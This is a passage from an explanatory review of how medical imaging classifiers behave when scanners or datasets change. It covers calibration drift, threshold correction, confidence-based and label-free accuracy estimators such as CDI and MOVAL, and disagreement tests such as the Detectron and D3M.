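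Accuracy improves after the fall in scores because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1. A hospital would therefore consider this shift beneficial if it judged the model by accuracy, and harmless if it used AUC. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores is 0.5 for both shifts because it ignores the direction of the change.

Moving the threshold along with the scores would undo the harm completely, but it could not fix a decline in ranking accuracy like PathGen-CLIP's at site 4.

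### The same slides on five scanners

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) isolated the scanner's effect, which comparisons between hospitals rarely can. The study used 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each from a different patient and each scanned on five devices. The tissue, stain and correct answer are identical across a slide's five images, so any consistent difference in a model's output must come from the scanning. Two of the devices were the same Hamamatsu model and served as a control. The others were a Philips and two different Grundium models.

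They tested 14 frozen feature extractors (encoders). Thirteen were pathology models and one was a ResNet trained on everyday photographs. They trained classifiers on top of each extractor for five tasks: predicting three tumour markers (ER, PR and HER2), separating low-grade from high-grade tumours, and sorting tumours into three grades. They trained each classifier ten times, using different subsets of slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

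Cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, measured how far apart scans of the same slide were. UNI and UNI2-h had the largest average distances. The ResNet and the vision-language models CONCH and CONCHv1.5 had among the smallest. The ResNet's result was misleading because the model placed all slides close together, so two scans of one slide were bound to be close too.

Thiringer and colleagues showed this with a matching test. For each slide, they found the nearest embedding among the images from another scanner and checked whether it came from the same slide. Between the 20× Grundium and the Philips, the match was correct for 81.8% of slides with CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. The ResNet ranked near the bottom. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, nearly every match was correct with every extractor.

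The AUCs changed much less and stayed largely similar across scanners. The modern transformer-based extractors also had similar AUCs, given the confidence intervals. Grading was an exception, with most extractors having consistently lower AUCs on the 20× Grundium. The study could also have missed modest losses in some tasks. Only 8.8% of the slides (at most 34) were HER2-positive, and an AUC of about 0.75 computed from so few positives has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. Comparing scanners on the same slides is more precise, but not enough to rule out a small loss.

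The classifiers' yes-or-no results were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues treated the five scanners as five raters and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the results always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER. A kappa of 0.85 means that a classifier's result differs between two scanners for about 7.5% of slides if it labels half of them positive, and a kappa of 0.4 means that the result differs for about 11% if it labels one in ten positive.

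To see why the answers changed, they plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another. Identical probabilities would lie on the diagonal. For most pairs of scanners, the points curved systematically away from it, so one scanner tended to produce higher probabilities than the other over at least part of the range. The two Hamamatsu devices agreed almost perfectly in the examples shown.

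Thiringer and colleagues call these differences calibration shifts, although the plots compare predicted probabilities between scanners, not with the patients' diagnoses. Because the patients are the same, a model whose average probability differs between two scanners can't be well calibrated on both. A threshold chosen on one scanner may therefore give a different sensitivity and specificity on the other.

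A model with stable embeddings could still produce unstable probabilities. H0-mini, a small model trained partly for robustness, did well on several embedding measures, but its probabilities still shifted between scanners. Newer and larger models were not consistently more stable, and the most stable models, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, did not have the highest AUCs.

### Mammography thresholds on new machines

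In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues set a mammography classifier's threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on images from Hologic machines. They then tested the classifier on images from three other manufacturers' machines. It maintained its AUC on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially.

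The worst case was the IMS Giotto machine, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1) was 0.295. Those images came from Hungary and the reference images from Britain, so differences between the two groups of women may have contributed. The index was 0.599 on the Siemens machine and 0.644 on the GE machine, and correcting the balance barely changed it. Youden's index can stay the same despite this kind of harm, because a gain in specificity can offset an equal loss of sensitivity.

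*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes the same problem in a live trial of Google's system, in which the AI's output did not affect patient care. The developers had set the threshold using images from 2016 and deployed the system at two London screening services in 2023. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the earlier data and the trial. But the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, a difference of 70 to 75 women per 1,000. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold, and the AI flagged 6.7% and 10% over the rest of the trial.

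The age of a machine can matter even within one brand. In the study's older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

A shared threshold can also cause opposite errors on different devices. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. They compared the best single threshold, 23, with a separate threshold for each device.

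| Device | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Own threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 76.9% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 95.4% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |

At the shared threshold, the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips device, but only 4 of the 82 they had found on the other two devices. Separate thresholds reduced the Philips misses to 8. Blum and colleagues still consider performance on that device poor, and suggest that some devices may need to be used without AI. The separate thresholds would probably perform worse in practice, because they were chosen and tested on the same mammograms.

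*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also attributes differences in AI's effect on recall rates to the choice of threshold and the handling of disagreements between readers, not to the algorithm. Across six studies, AI raised recall in some programmes and lowered it in others.

### Correcting the scores without labels

If a new scanner changes the scores but not the ranking, a hospital may be able to correct them without any diagnoses. Roschewitz and colleagues call their method unsupervised prediction alignment. It has three steps:

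1. Collect the model's predictions on a reference set and on a batch of images from the new scanner, and work out the cumulative distribution of each.
2. Fit a function, made of straight-line segments, that converts each new prediction to the reference prediction at the same percentile.
3. Apply the function to every later prediction from that scanner, and keep the old threshold.

In symbols, a prediction p becomes F⁻¹(G(p)), where G(p) is the share of new predictions at or below p, and F⁻¹ gives the reference prediction at that percentile. Suppose that 95% of predictions on the new scanner are at or below 0.40, and 95% of the reference predictions, from the old scanner, were at or below 0.25. A new prediction of 0.40 then becomes 0.25. This mapping keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

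Alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three mammography machines. On the Giotto images, Youden's index rose from 0.295 to 0.651. In one example, the expected calibration error rose from 0.13 on the reference data to 0.29 on a new scanner, then fell to 0.14 after alignment. Mammograms from about 250 women on the new machine were enough for good results, and a busy screening centre can collect that many within days.

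The method also restored the balance for a tumour classifier at sites 4 and 5 of Camelyon17. Unlike PathGen-CLIP, this classifier had kept its AUC at both hospitals. In simulations, the method worked when one scanner gradually replaced another and when a software update sharpened the images. It used a separate correction for each scanner, based on the previous two weeks of images.

Alignment works only if the AUC hasn't dropped on the new scanner, because the method can't repair the model's ranking of patients. The disease must also be about as common as in the reference set, because alignment makes the model flag the same share of patients as before.

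A change in prevalence can make the correction harmful. In the earlier two-dimensional example, half the images show disease, and sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. If the diseased share falls to 20% and the scanner stays the same, the share of images the classifier flags drops from 50% to about 30%, as it should. Alignment would push that share back to 50%, and specificity would fall to 61%. Prevalence differed much less in the mammography tests, with cancer in 2.5% of the reference images and 1.8–1.9% of the others.

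Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. If the new prevalence is known, a hospital can resample the reference set to match it. They also suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so staff can look for other causes.

A simpler approach moves the threshold without changing the scores. In a test on children's chest X-rays, *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) found that a threshold carried over from validation data gave a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.787. Matching the threshold to an assumed prevalence, without labels, raised balanced accuracy to 0.863, close to the 0.870 the best possible threshold would have given. This approach also depends on knowing the prevalence.

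### Does good calibration carry over to new data?

Developers often calibrate a model before release, but recent benchmarks give little reason to expect the calibration to last. The blood-cell classifiers described earlier became far worse calibrated on new datasets, and this was not unusual.

In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested medical and general vision-language models on retinal photographs, tissue images and chest X-rays. With standard training, the average calibration error was higher on unfamiliar datasets in all 12 settings. In one chest X-ray setting, accuracy rose from 66% to 79% on the unfamiliar data, while calibration error rose from 24% to 29%. Calibration can therefore worsen even when accuracy improves. The gain in accuracy does not mean that the shift helped the model, because the datasets differ in difficulty and in their mix of cases.

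They also ranked seven calibration methods on familiar data and again on new data. Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, so a method's success on familiar data barely predicted its success on new data. None of the correlations was significantly positive, but with only seven methods a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could have missed moderate ones.

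Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides with different stains. Models that started from a foundation model were better calibrated on shifted data than models trained from scratch. For single models, adding some unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the calibration also helped. Many of these gains came with worse calibration on familiar data, so a hospital might end up with a worse-calibrated model if the shift never happens.

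Temperature scaling with the added texture images was one of the most consistent methods in that study. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a positive constant, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme. It can correct overconfidence, but it can't undo a uniform rise in the scores. In a two-class model with a 50% threshold, the predicted class depends on the sign of the raw score, which this division doesn't change.

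Making embeddings less sensitive to scanners does not necessarily improve calibration. The training method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* raised the robustness index of all seven foundation models, but calibration got worse for several of them.

In an extreme case reported in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), a head CT classifier still ranked images usefully under some conditions but detected at most 12.8% of positive slices at the standard 0.5 threshold. The researchers then chose new thresholds on validation data to keep sensitivity at 90% or more. On the test data, these gave a sensitivity of at least 97.9% but a specificity of only 0.5% to 37.4%.

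### What a monitoring team should decide in advance

A team that chooses its performance measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that looks stable. The measure should depend on how the clinic uses the model. If the clinic uses it to decide whom to recall, the team needs to measure sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use. If doctors read the probabilities, the team also needs to measure calibration. AUC is still worth tracking because it helps distinguish a loss of ranking ability from a shift that a new threshold could correct.

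The team should record the threshold for each scanner and software version, and decide who may change it and what evidence a change requires. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues note that automatic changes to an approved medical device need a plan agreed with regulators beforehand.

Sensitivity and specificity need separate tolerances, because a missed cancer and a false alarm are not equally harmful. The team also has to check that it could detect a breach of either. In the screening example, a centre that sees 250 women a week would recall about 34 instead of 14 after the scores rose, which staff could notice within a week or two. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 cancers, which means screening nearly 25,000 women, and their outcomes may not be known for years.

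Each scanner should count as a subgroup. If the new scanner in the example handled a fifth of the women, its recall rate would be 134 per 1,000, but the overall rate would rise only from 58 to 73 per 1,000. The team should also name the patient groups it will check. In the evaluation of Google's system, the AI somewhat overestimated risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, mostly at scores outside the range of the thresholds in use. Two other groups failed the study's test for sensitivity, but both had so few cancers that the results could have been due to chance. With so few cancers, a team may have to combine several years of data or accept a wider tolerance.

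## Is the model's own confidence a better warning?

A model's confidence can be a better warning than an input shift score because its probabilities depend on where each image lies relative to the decision boundary. If a new scanner moves every embedding parallel to the boundary, the shift score rises but the probabilities stay the same. If it moves tumour and normal images towards the boundary, their probabilities move towards 50%, which a hospital can see without knowing the patients' diagnoses. But a model can become less accurate without becoming less confident, and a hospital that monitors only confidence will miss the loss of accuracy.

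### A confidence index with a sign

Guan and Zhou turned this idea into a Confidence-based Degradation Index (CDI), which has two forms:

CDI_M = average of 2|p − 0.5|

CDI_H = 1 − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of tumour for each image in a batch. CDI_M uses the margin, the distance between p and 50%. CDI_H uses the binary entropy H, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. Both forms run from 0, when every prediction is a toss-up, to 1, when the model is certain about every image. For a batch of four images:

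| Predicted probability of tumour | Margin term | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Average (the index) | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The entropy form penalises moderate doubt more heavily, as the second row shows. Neither form uses a label, so the image in the fourth row contributes the same amount whether it shows healthy tissue or a missed tumour.

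Guan and Zhou subtracted the reference set's index from each batch's index. At site 4, where the AUC fell by about 0.25, CDI_M fell by 0.05 to 0.06. At site 5, where the AUC rose slightly, CDI_M rose by 0.09 to 0.12. CDI_H moved in the same direction as CDI_M at both sites. Unlike input shift scores, the change in the index has a sign, and that sign matched the direction of the AUC change at both hospitals.

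The size of the change in CDI_M was much less informative than its sign. CDI_M changed about twice as much at site 5 as at site 4, although the AUC changed only roughly an eighth to a quarter as much. Guan and Zhou also do not propose an alarm threshold or measure how much the index varies between hospitals where the model works well. Two sites are very little evidence, because random guessing would get both signs right a quarter of the time.

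In the metastasis experiment by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, however, changes in confidence tracked performance loss less closely than distances between features did.

### How the index can mislead

Suppose a classifier gives every healthy patient a probability of 0.05 and every diseased patient 0.70. With a 50% threshold, it makes no mistakes. The margin terms are 0.90 for healthy patients and 0.40 for diseased ones, so the index depends on how many of each there are:

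- With 10% prevalence, CDI_M = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85.
- With 50% prevalence, CDI_M = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65.

This fall of 0.20 is nearly four times the fall at site 4, yet the classifier is still right about every patient. CDI_H also falls, from 0.65 to 0.42. A screening clinic that began taking patients with symptoms could get a false alarm like this. The opposite change, from 50% to 10%, would raise the index and could hide a real loss. Guan and Zhou's experiment could not reveal this problem because half the images in every batch showed tumour.

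The index also rises when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose prevalence stays at 50%, but a new scanner makes diseased tissue look healthy, so the diseased patients also get a probability of 0.05. Sensitivity falls from 100% to zero, while CDI_M rises from 0.65 to 0.90.

The index can rise in less extreme cases too. In case (b) of the earlier two-dimensional example, every image moved one unit to the right and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 73.9%. If the classifier was well calibrated before the shift, CDI_M rises from 0.68 to 0.72, because its confidence rises more on the diseased images than it falls on the healthy ones.

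In that case, the share of images the classifier flags would be a better clue, since it rises from 50% to 74%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) similarly compares the predicted probabilities for each class with the class frequencies in the training data. In a hospital, this would help only if prevalence had stayed about the same or staff knew how it had changed.

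The index can also mislead when the decision threshold is not 50%. If a clinic refers every patient with a probability above 10%, a patient at 12% is a borderline case, but the margin term is 0.76, which suggests high confidence. Guan and Zhou's formula for CDI_M allows a threshold other than 0.5, but the entropy form always places the greatest uncertainty at 50%.

### Turning confidence into predicted accuracy

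A hospital would rather have an estimate of accuracy than an index. The simplest estimator is **average confidence**, the mean probability the model assigns to its answers. If a model is well calibrated and 90% confident on average, about 90% of its answers should be correct. With two classes, average confidence equals (1 + CDI_M)/2, so the two rise and fall together.

At site 4, average confidence therefore fell by only 2.5 to 3 percentage points. Guan and Zhou report AUC, not accuracy, but if the scores followed the bell curves of the two-dimensional example, a fall in AUC from 0.94 to 0.70 would mean that accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points. The change in average confidence would have correctly indicated a drop in accuracy but missed most of its size.

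The same thing happened outside medicine. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) followed a classifier trained on Telegram data from January. By May, its error rate had risen from 13% to 35%, while its average confidence had fallen only from 79% to 76%. Between March and May, confidence rose slightly while the error rate increased.

A variant called **difference of confidences** starts from the accuracy measured on the reference set and adds the change in average confidence. This corrects for overconfidence the model had before the shift, but not for any that the shift adds.

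Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed **average thresholded confidence**, which counts confident answers instead of averaging them:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference images.
2. Find the confidence level that the same share of those images exceeds. If accuracy is 90%, this is the level that 90% of the images exceed.
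3. Take the share of new images above that level as the predicted accuracy.

If 82% of the new images exceed the threshold, the predicted accuracy is 82%. This threshold is different from the one that separates "tumour" from "normal".

The two-dimensional example gives a rough idea of how these estimators behave:

| Change | Actual accuracy | Predicted by average confidence | Predicted by thresholded confidence |
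|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| (a) Images move along the boundary | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| (b) All images move to the right | 0.739 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| (c) The classes move together | 0.691 | 0.796 | 0.772 |
| (d) The classes move apart | 0.933 | 0.895 | 0.913 |

Both methods are correctly unaffected by the large but harmless shift in (a), and both predict the right direction of change in (c) and (d). Thresholded confidence is more accurate, but it still predicts less than half of the loss in (c). In (b), both predict a small improvement, but accuracy fell by 10 points.

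Garg and colleagues tested the methods mainly on everyday photographs and text. On natural shifts of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, accuracy estimates from thresholded confidence were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, and those from average confidence by 6.0. Both methods did much worse when the new images showed subtypes missing from the training data. On one collection of images of living things, the errors were 11.4 and 26.1 points.

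### Calibrating each class separately

MOVAL, a free software tool, extends these methods to medical images. Its developers, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, argue in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that a single correction for all classes works badly when one class is much more common than the others. A model trained on such data tends to be overconfident when it predicts the common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. MOVAL therefore learns a separate correction for each predicted class.

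The prevalence example shows why separate corrections for each predicted class help. At 10% prevalence, the classifier's average confidence is 92.5% and its accuracy is 100%, so a single correction adds 7.5 points. If prevalence rises to 50%, average confidence falls to 82.5% and the corrected estimate falls to 90%, although accuracy is still 100%. Separate corrections would add 5 points to the confidence of every "healthy" answer and 30 to that of every "diseased" one, which gives the correct 100% at either prevalence.

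Real classifiers make mistakes, so the correction is less exact. If sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, then 84% of positive predictions are correct when half the patients have the disease, but 57% are correct when only a fifth do. A correction learned at one prevalence will be somewhat wrong at the other. Li and colleagues report that MOVAL is not highly sensitive to such changes, but generally works best when the class proportions match.

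Separate corrections also let MOVAL estimate measures other than accuracy. For sensitivity, it uses

estimated sensitivity = (sum of p over flagged cases) / (sum of p over all cases)

where p is the corrected probability of disease. The denominator is the expected number of diseased patients, and the numerator is the expected number of those that the model flags. MOVAL adjusts the corrections until the estimate matches the sensitivity measured on labelled reference data, then applies them unchanged to the new data. Its recommended version, the MOVAL Ensemble, averages the corrected probabilities from three estimation methods, some of which use entropy or other measures of confidence.

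Li and colleagues tested the tool on skin-lesion photographs and on networks that outline organs or lesions in MRI scans. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, on data from other institutions or scanners. The methods estimated accuracy for skin lesions and overlap with the correct outline for the MRI tasks.

| Task | New datasets | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | MOVAL Ensemble |
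|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Heart MRI | 4 | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate MRI | 5 | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain-lesion MRI | 12 | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

On the first three tasks, the ensemble was accurate enough to detect a large loss. On brain lesions, where the network was trained on data from a single scanner, its estimates were off by an average of 25.5 points, which made them nearly useless. One of the tool's individual methods had a smaller error there, 16.8 points, but a hospital without labels would not have known to choose it.

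The 28 datasets in the table are also a small part of the evidence. The other 421 of the 449 shifts in the main tests were simulated, for example by adding blur or noise. Li and colleagues used different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, so a hospital with a new task may get less accurate estimates.

The ensemble estimated accuracy better than AUC and sensitivity, the measures a screening clinic needs most. Across the three classification tasks, two of which used everyday photographs, its average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 8.1 for AUC and 15.8 for sensitivity. If those figures held in a clinic, the ensemble would probably detect a loss as large as PathGen-CLIP's at site 4, but it could not show whether sensitivity had fallen by more than a tolerance of 5 points.

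### The assumption that calibration survives

All these estimators assume that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy before and after the shift. If answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time on the old scanner, they must still be right about 80% of the time on the new one. Li and colleagues call this "an assumption, not a guarantee", because checking it requires labels from the new data.

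The assumption failed for Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell classifiers. Their calibration error on new datasets was 0.35, mostly from overconfidence, so average confidence would have overestimated their accuracy by roughly 35 percentage points.

Garg and colleagues proved that even perfect knowledge of the old images, their labels and the new images is not generally enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the new images. An assumption about the shift must also determine P(Y|X), the probability of each diagnosis for a given image, on the new data. So no single estimator works for every kind of shift. In the earlier example of a new guideline, where accuracy fell to 67.1%, every estimator described here would still predict 84.1%.

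*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that P(Y|X) has not changed. Even when that assumption holds, estimators based on confidence can fail because the model can be badly calibrated on images unlike its training images.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) studied the same weakness in individual predictions before MOVAL. Their paper, *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, defines a silent failure as a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence. They compared nine ways of scoring confidence on chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and microscope images of cells, and found that none reliably prevented silent failures.

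Their measure sets aside the least confident cases one by one, calculates the error rate among the remaining cases at each step, and averages the results. With the model's highest class probability as the confidence score, this average rose from 15.3% to 23.1% on chest X-rays from a different collection. On skin lesions, it rose from 0.5% to 0.8% when the images came from another clinical centre, but from 0.5% to 49.3% when they showed lesion types missing from the training data. Some of these increases reflect a less accurate classifier as well as less useful confidence scores.

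Bungert and colleagues found that some malignant lesions at one cancer centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, which made them resemble benign lesions. The classifier placed them deep among the benign lesions and confidently misclassified them.

Average confidence can still estimate accuracy across a whole batch when some failures are silent. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, about 50 will be wrong, and average confidence will correctly predict 95% accuracy. The estimate fails when a shift makes confident errors more common than they were in the reference data.

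In their study of 420 models, Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of three models gave better calibration on shifted data than using the models singly. A hospital with one commercial product usually can't do this. Measuring how far each image is from the reference set can also help, because the model's confidence deserves less trust on images very unlike that set. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) adds such a check to confidence-based estimates of accuracy.

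## Which tests are built to react only to harmful shifts?

Some tests use unlabelled data to check for signs that a model's answers have become unreliable. They can separate harmful shifts from benign ones only if certain assumptions about the shift hold. Other tests measure the model's errors on a labelled sample of new cases. These can identify harmful shifts of any kind, but may need hundreds or thousands of labels.

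### Looking for classifiers that disagree

Many different classifiers can fit the same training data about equally well. They give nearly the same answers on images like the training images, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. When they disagree, the training data don't determine which answer is right. A disagreement test searches for other classifiers that fit the training data about as well as the deployed one, and raises an alarm if they disagree with it much more often on new images than on reference images.

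Ginsberg and colleagues built a test of this kind called the Detectron. It needs the deployed classifier, its training data and a small batch of N new images without labels. With two classes, it works as follows:

1. Label each new image with the opposite of the deployed classifier's answer.
2. Train a rival classifier on the original training data plus these new images. Each new image has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so contradicting the deployed classifier on all of them counts for less than getting one training image right.
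3. Set aside the new images on which the rival succeeded in disagreeing, and train another rival on the rest. Continue for up to five rivals.
4. Calculate the share of new images on which at least one rival disagreed.
5. Run the same procedure 100 times on batches of N reference images that the classifier has not seen. Raise an alarm if the share for the new images is higher than 95% of the reference shares.

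Step 5 is necessary because a flexible network can eventually learn to disagree with almost any answers on a small batch. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the rivals for too long, the rivals disagreed on nearly all images, both new and familiar. The test therefore checks whether disagreement is easier to produce on the new images than on familiar ones.

With the Detectron, someone has to train new networks for every batch. The hospital also needs the training data, which the makers of commercial products rarely share.

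### How D3M avoids retraining

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes a test called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which needs neither training data nor further training once the classifier is in use. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developers give the classifier a Bayesian last layer. An ordinary last layer produces one raw score per class, whereas this one produces a range of plausible scores. The deployed answer comes from averaging over that range.
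2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of m reference images and draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the last layer. For each set, they calculate the share of images on which it differs from the deployed answers. The largest of the 5,000 shares is the batch's maximum disagreement rate. They repeat this for 1,000 random batches.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the maximum disagreement rate for m new images in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result reaches a high quantile of the 1,000 reference values, such as the 90th percentile for a false alarm rate of 10%.

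In symbols, the maximum disagreement rate is

φ = maximum over k of (1/m) × (number of images where ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ)

where ȳᵢ is the deployed answer for image i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer in the k-th alternative set.

Suppose the classifier is 90% confident about each of 20 images. Alternative sets of answers then differ from the deployed answers on two images on average, but the most different of 5,000 sets typically differs on eight, so φ is 40%. If confidence falls to 80%, the most different set typically differs on 11 images, and φ rises to 55%.

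In this example, φ depends only on the model's confidence. D3M works in a similar way in practice, because it draws the answers for each image separately, using the model's own probabilities. It therefore behaves much like the confidence indices in the previous section and is likely to miss a shift that makes the model confidently wrong.

### How D3M compares with shift detectors

The table shows how often each test raised an alarm on small batches of new Camelyon17 images from site 5. Networks trained on sites 1 to 3 lose accuracy there, so an alarm was always correct.

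| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| KS tests on output probabilities | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Entropy of several networks' predictions | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Domain classifier | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
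| H-divergence (compares density models) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

When given 10 or 20 images, both disagreement tests did much better than the shift detectors, but several of the detectors did nearly as well as the tests with 50.

The comparison makes D3M look better than it is. D3M ran with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, but the figures for the other tests are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. D3M's developers also chose its settings partly by how well they detected these same harmful shifts, which a hospital cannot do for a failure that has not happened yet.

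More importantly, the table cannot show whether any of these tests ignores benign shifts, because every shift in it was harmful. A test that raised an alarm at any change would have scored 1.00. Ginsberg and colleagues measured the Detectron's false alarms only on unshifted data.

D3M's results also varied widely between runs. On the heart disease data, with batches of 50 patients, it detected the shift 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. With batches of 20, the average was 25% and the standard deviation 28 points. A hospital would install one trained copy, which might detect shifts much less often than the average. Batches of 200 mostly solved this problem, with an average of 99% and a standard deviation of 1 point.

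These averages exclude any run that raised false alarms on more than 10% of fresh reference batches. A developer could run the same check before release, since it needs only reference data, but it would not reveal a copy that is bad at detecting harmful shifts.

### The hospital records test

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* includes one test on a benign shift, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model used about 900 features, such as laboratory results and vital signs, to predict whether each patient would die within 14 days. It was trained on data from patients admitted up to mid-2017. D3M then monitored it on later patients in batches of 200, one half-year at a time, until the end of 2021.

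The model's performance fell little or not at all over those years. D3M rarely raised an alarm, and the other methods raised more.

A monitor that never reacts would also pass this test, so the researchers tried a harmful shift as well. They trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance dropped clearly as that share grew, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best of the other methods.

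Together, the two results suggest that D3M can tell some harmful shifts from some benign ones. But the harmful shift was drastic, and every method detected it. Deaths within 14 days were almost ten times as common in the older group. The benign shift was a gradual change in patient records. Neither shift resembles a new scanner, which can change every image at once without reducing accuracy.

### Why a label-free test needs assumptions

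No label-free test can work for every possible shift. A model could give the same answers on the same new images in two cases, one where every answer is correct and one where every answer is wrong. A label-free test uses only the images and the answers, so it must give the same result in both cases and will be mistaken in one of them.

If such a test raises an alarm on at most 5% of batches in the first case, it also detects at most 5% of the failures in the second. It can do better only with an assumption that rules out one of the two cases.

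D3M's theory assumes that the labelling rule has not changed. In that case, if the model's error rate rises on the new data, some classifier that is accurate on the reference data must disagree with the model more often on the new data than on the reference data. The true labelling rule is one such classifier, provided that it belongs to the family of classifiers under consideration.

The theory also depends on the reverse claim, that more disagreement implies more errors, and the proof of that claim has a gap. It requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error rate on the reference data and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But two classifiers disagreeing is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the condition.

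The theory's guarantee against false alarms is similarly limited. It covers shifts on which no accurate rival disagrees more than before, which are not the same as shifts that leave accuracy unchanged. It also applies to an idealised D3M that searches all the rivals, whereas the working version only samples from the last layer.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows that disagreement between classifiers can rise even when a shift doesn't reduce accuracy. In (a), where the shift is harmless, the classifier with its boundary tilted by 10 degrees would qualify as a rival to the upright one because it is almost as accurate on the original images (0.838 versus 0.841). The two disagree on 3.4% of the original images but on 21% of the shifted ones, so a test that finds this rival could raise an alarm about a harmless shift.

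More varied training data would reduce this problem. If the training images had come from many scanners and their standard deviation along x₂ had been 5 instead of 1, the tilted classifier's accuracy would have been 0.773, and a disagreement test would have rejected it as a rival.

The opposite failure occurs in (b), where the images move across the boundary and accuracy falls by 10 points. Yet a rival with its boundary at x₁ = 0.2 disagrees with the deployed classifier on slightly fewer images after the shift (4.6%) than before it (4.8%). This shift breaks D3M's assumption, because the same embedding now indicates a different probability of disease.

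Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) describe another label-free method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each case. Using labelled reference data, they choose a cutoff so that most cases with predicted errors above it have large actual errors. They then raise an alarm if the share of new cases above the cutoff rises too far.

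The second model can be useful even when it is quite inaccurate. In tests on four tabular datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but after the data shifted, usually no more than a quarter of the cases it picked out had small errors.

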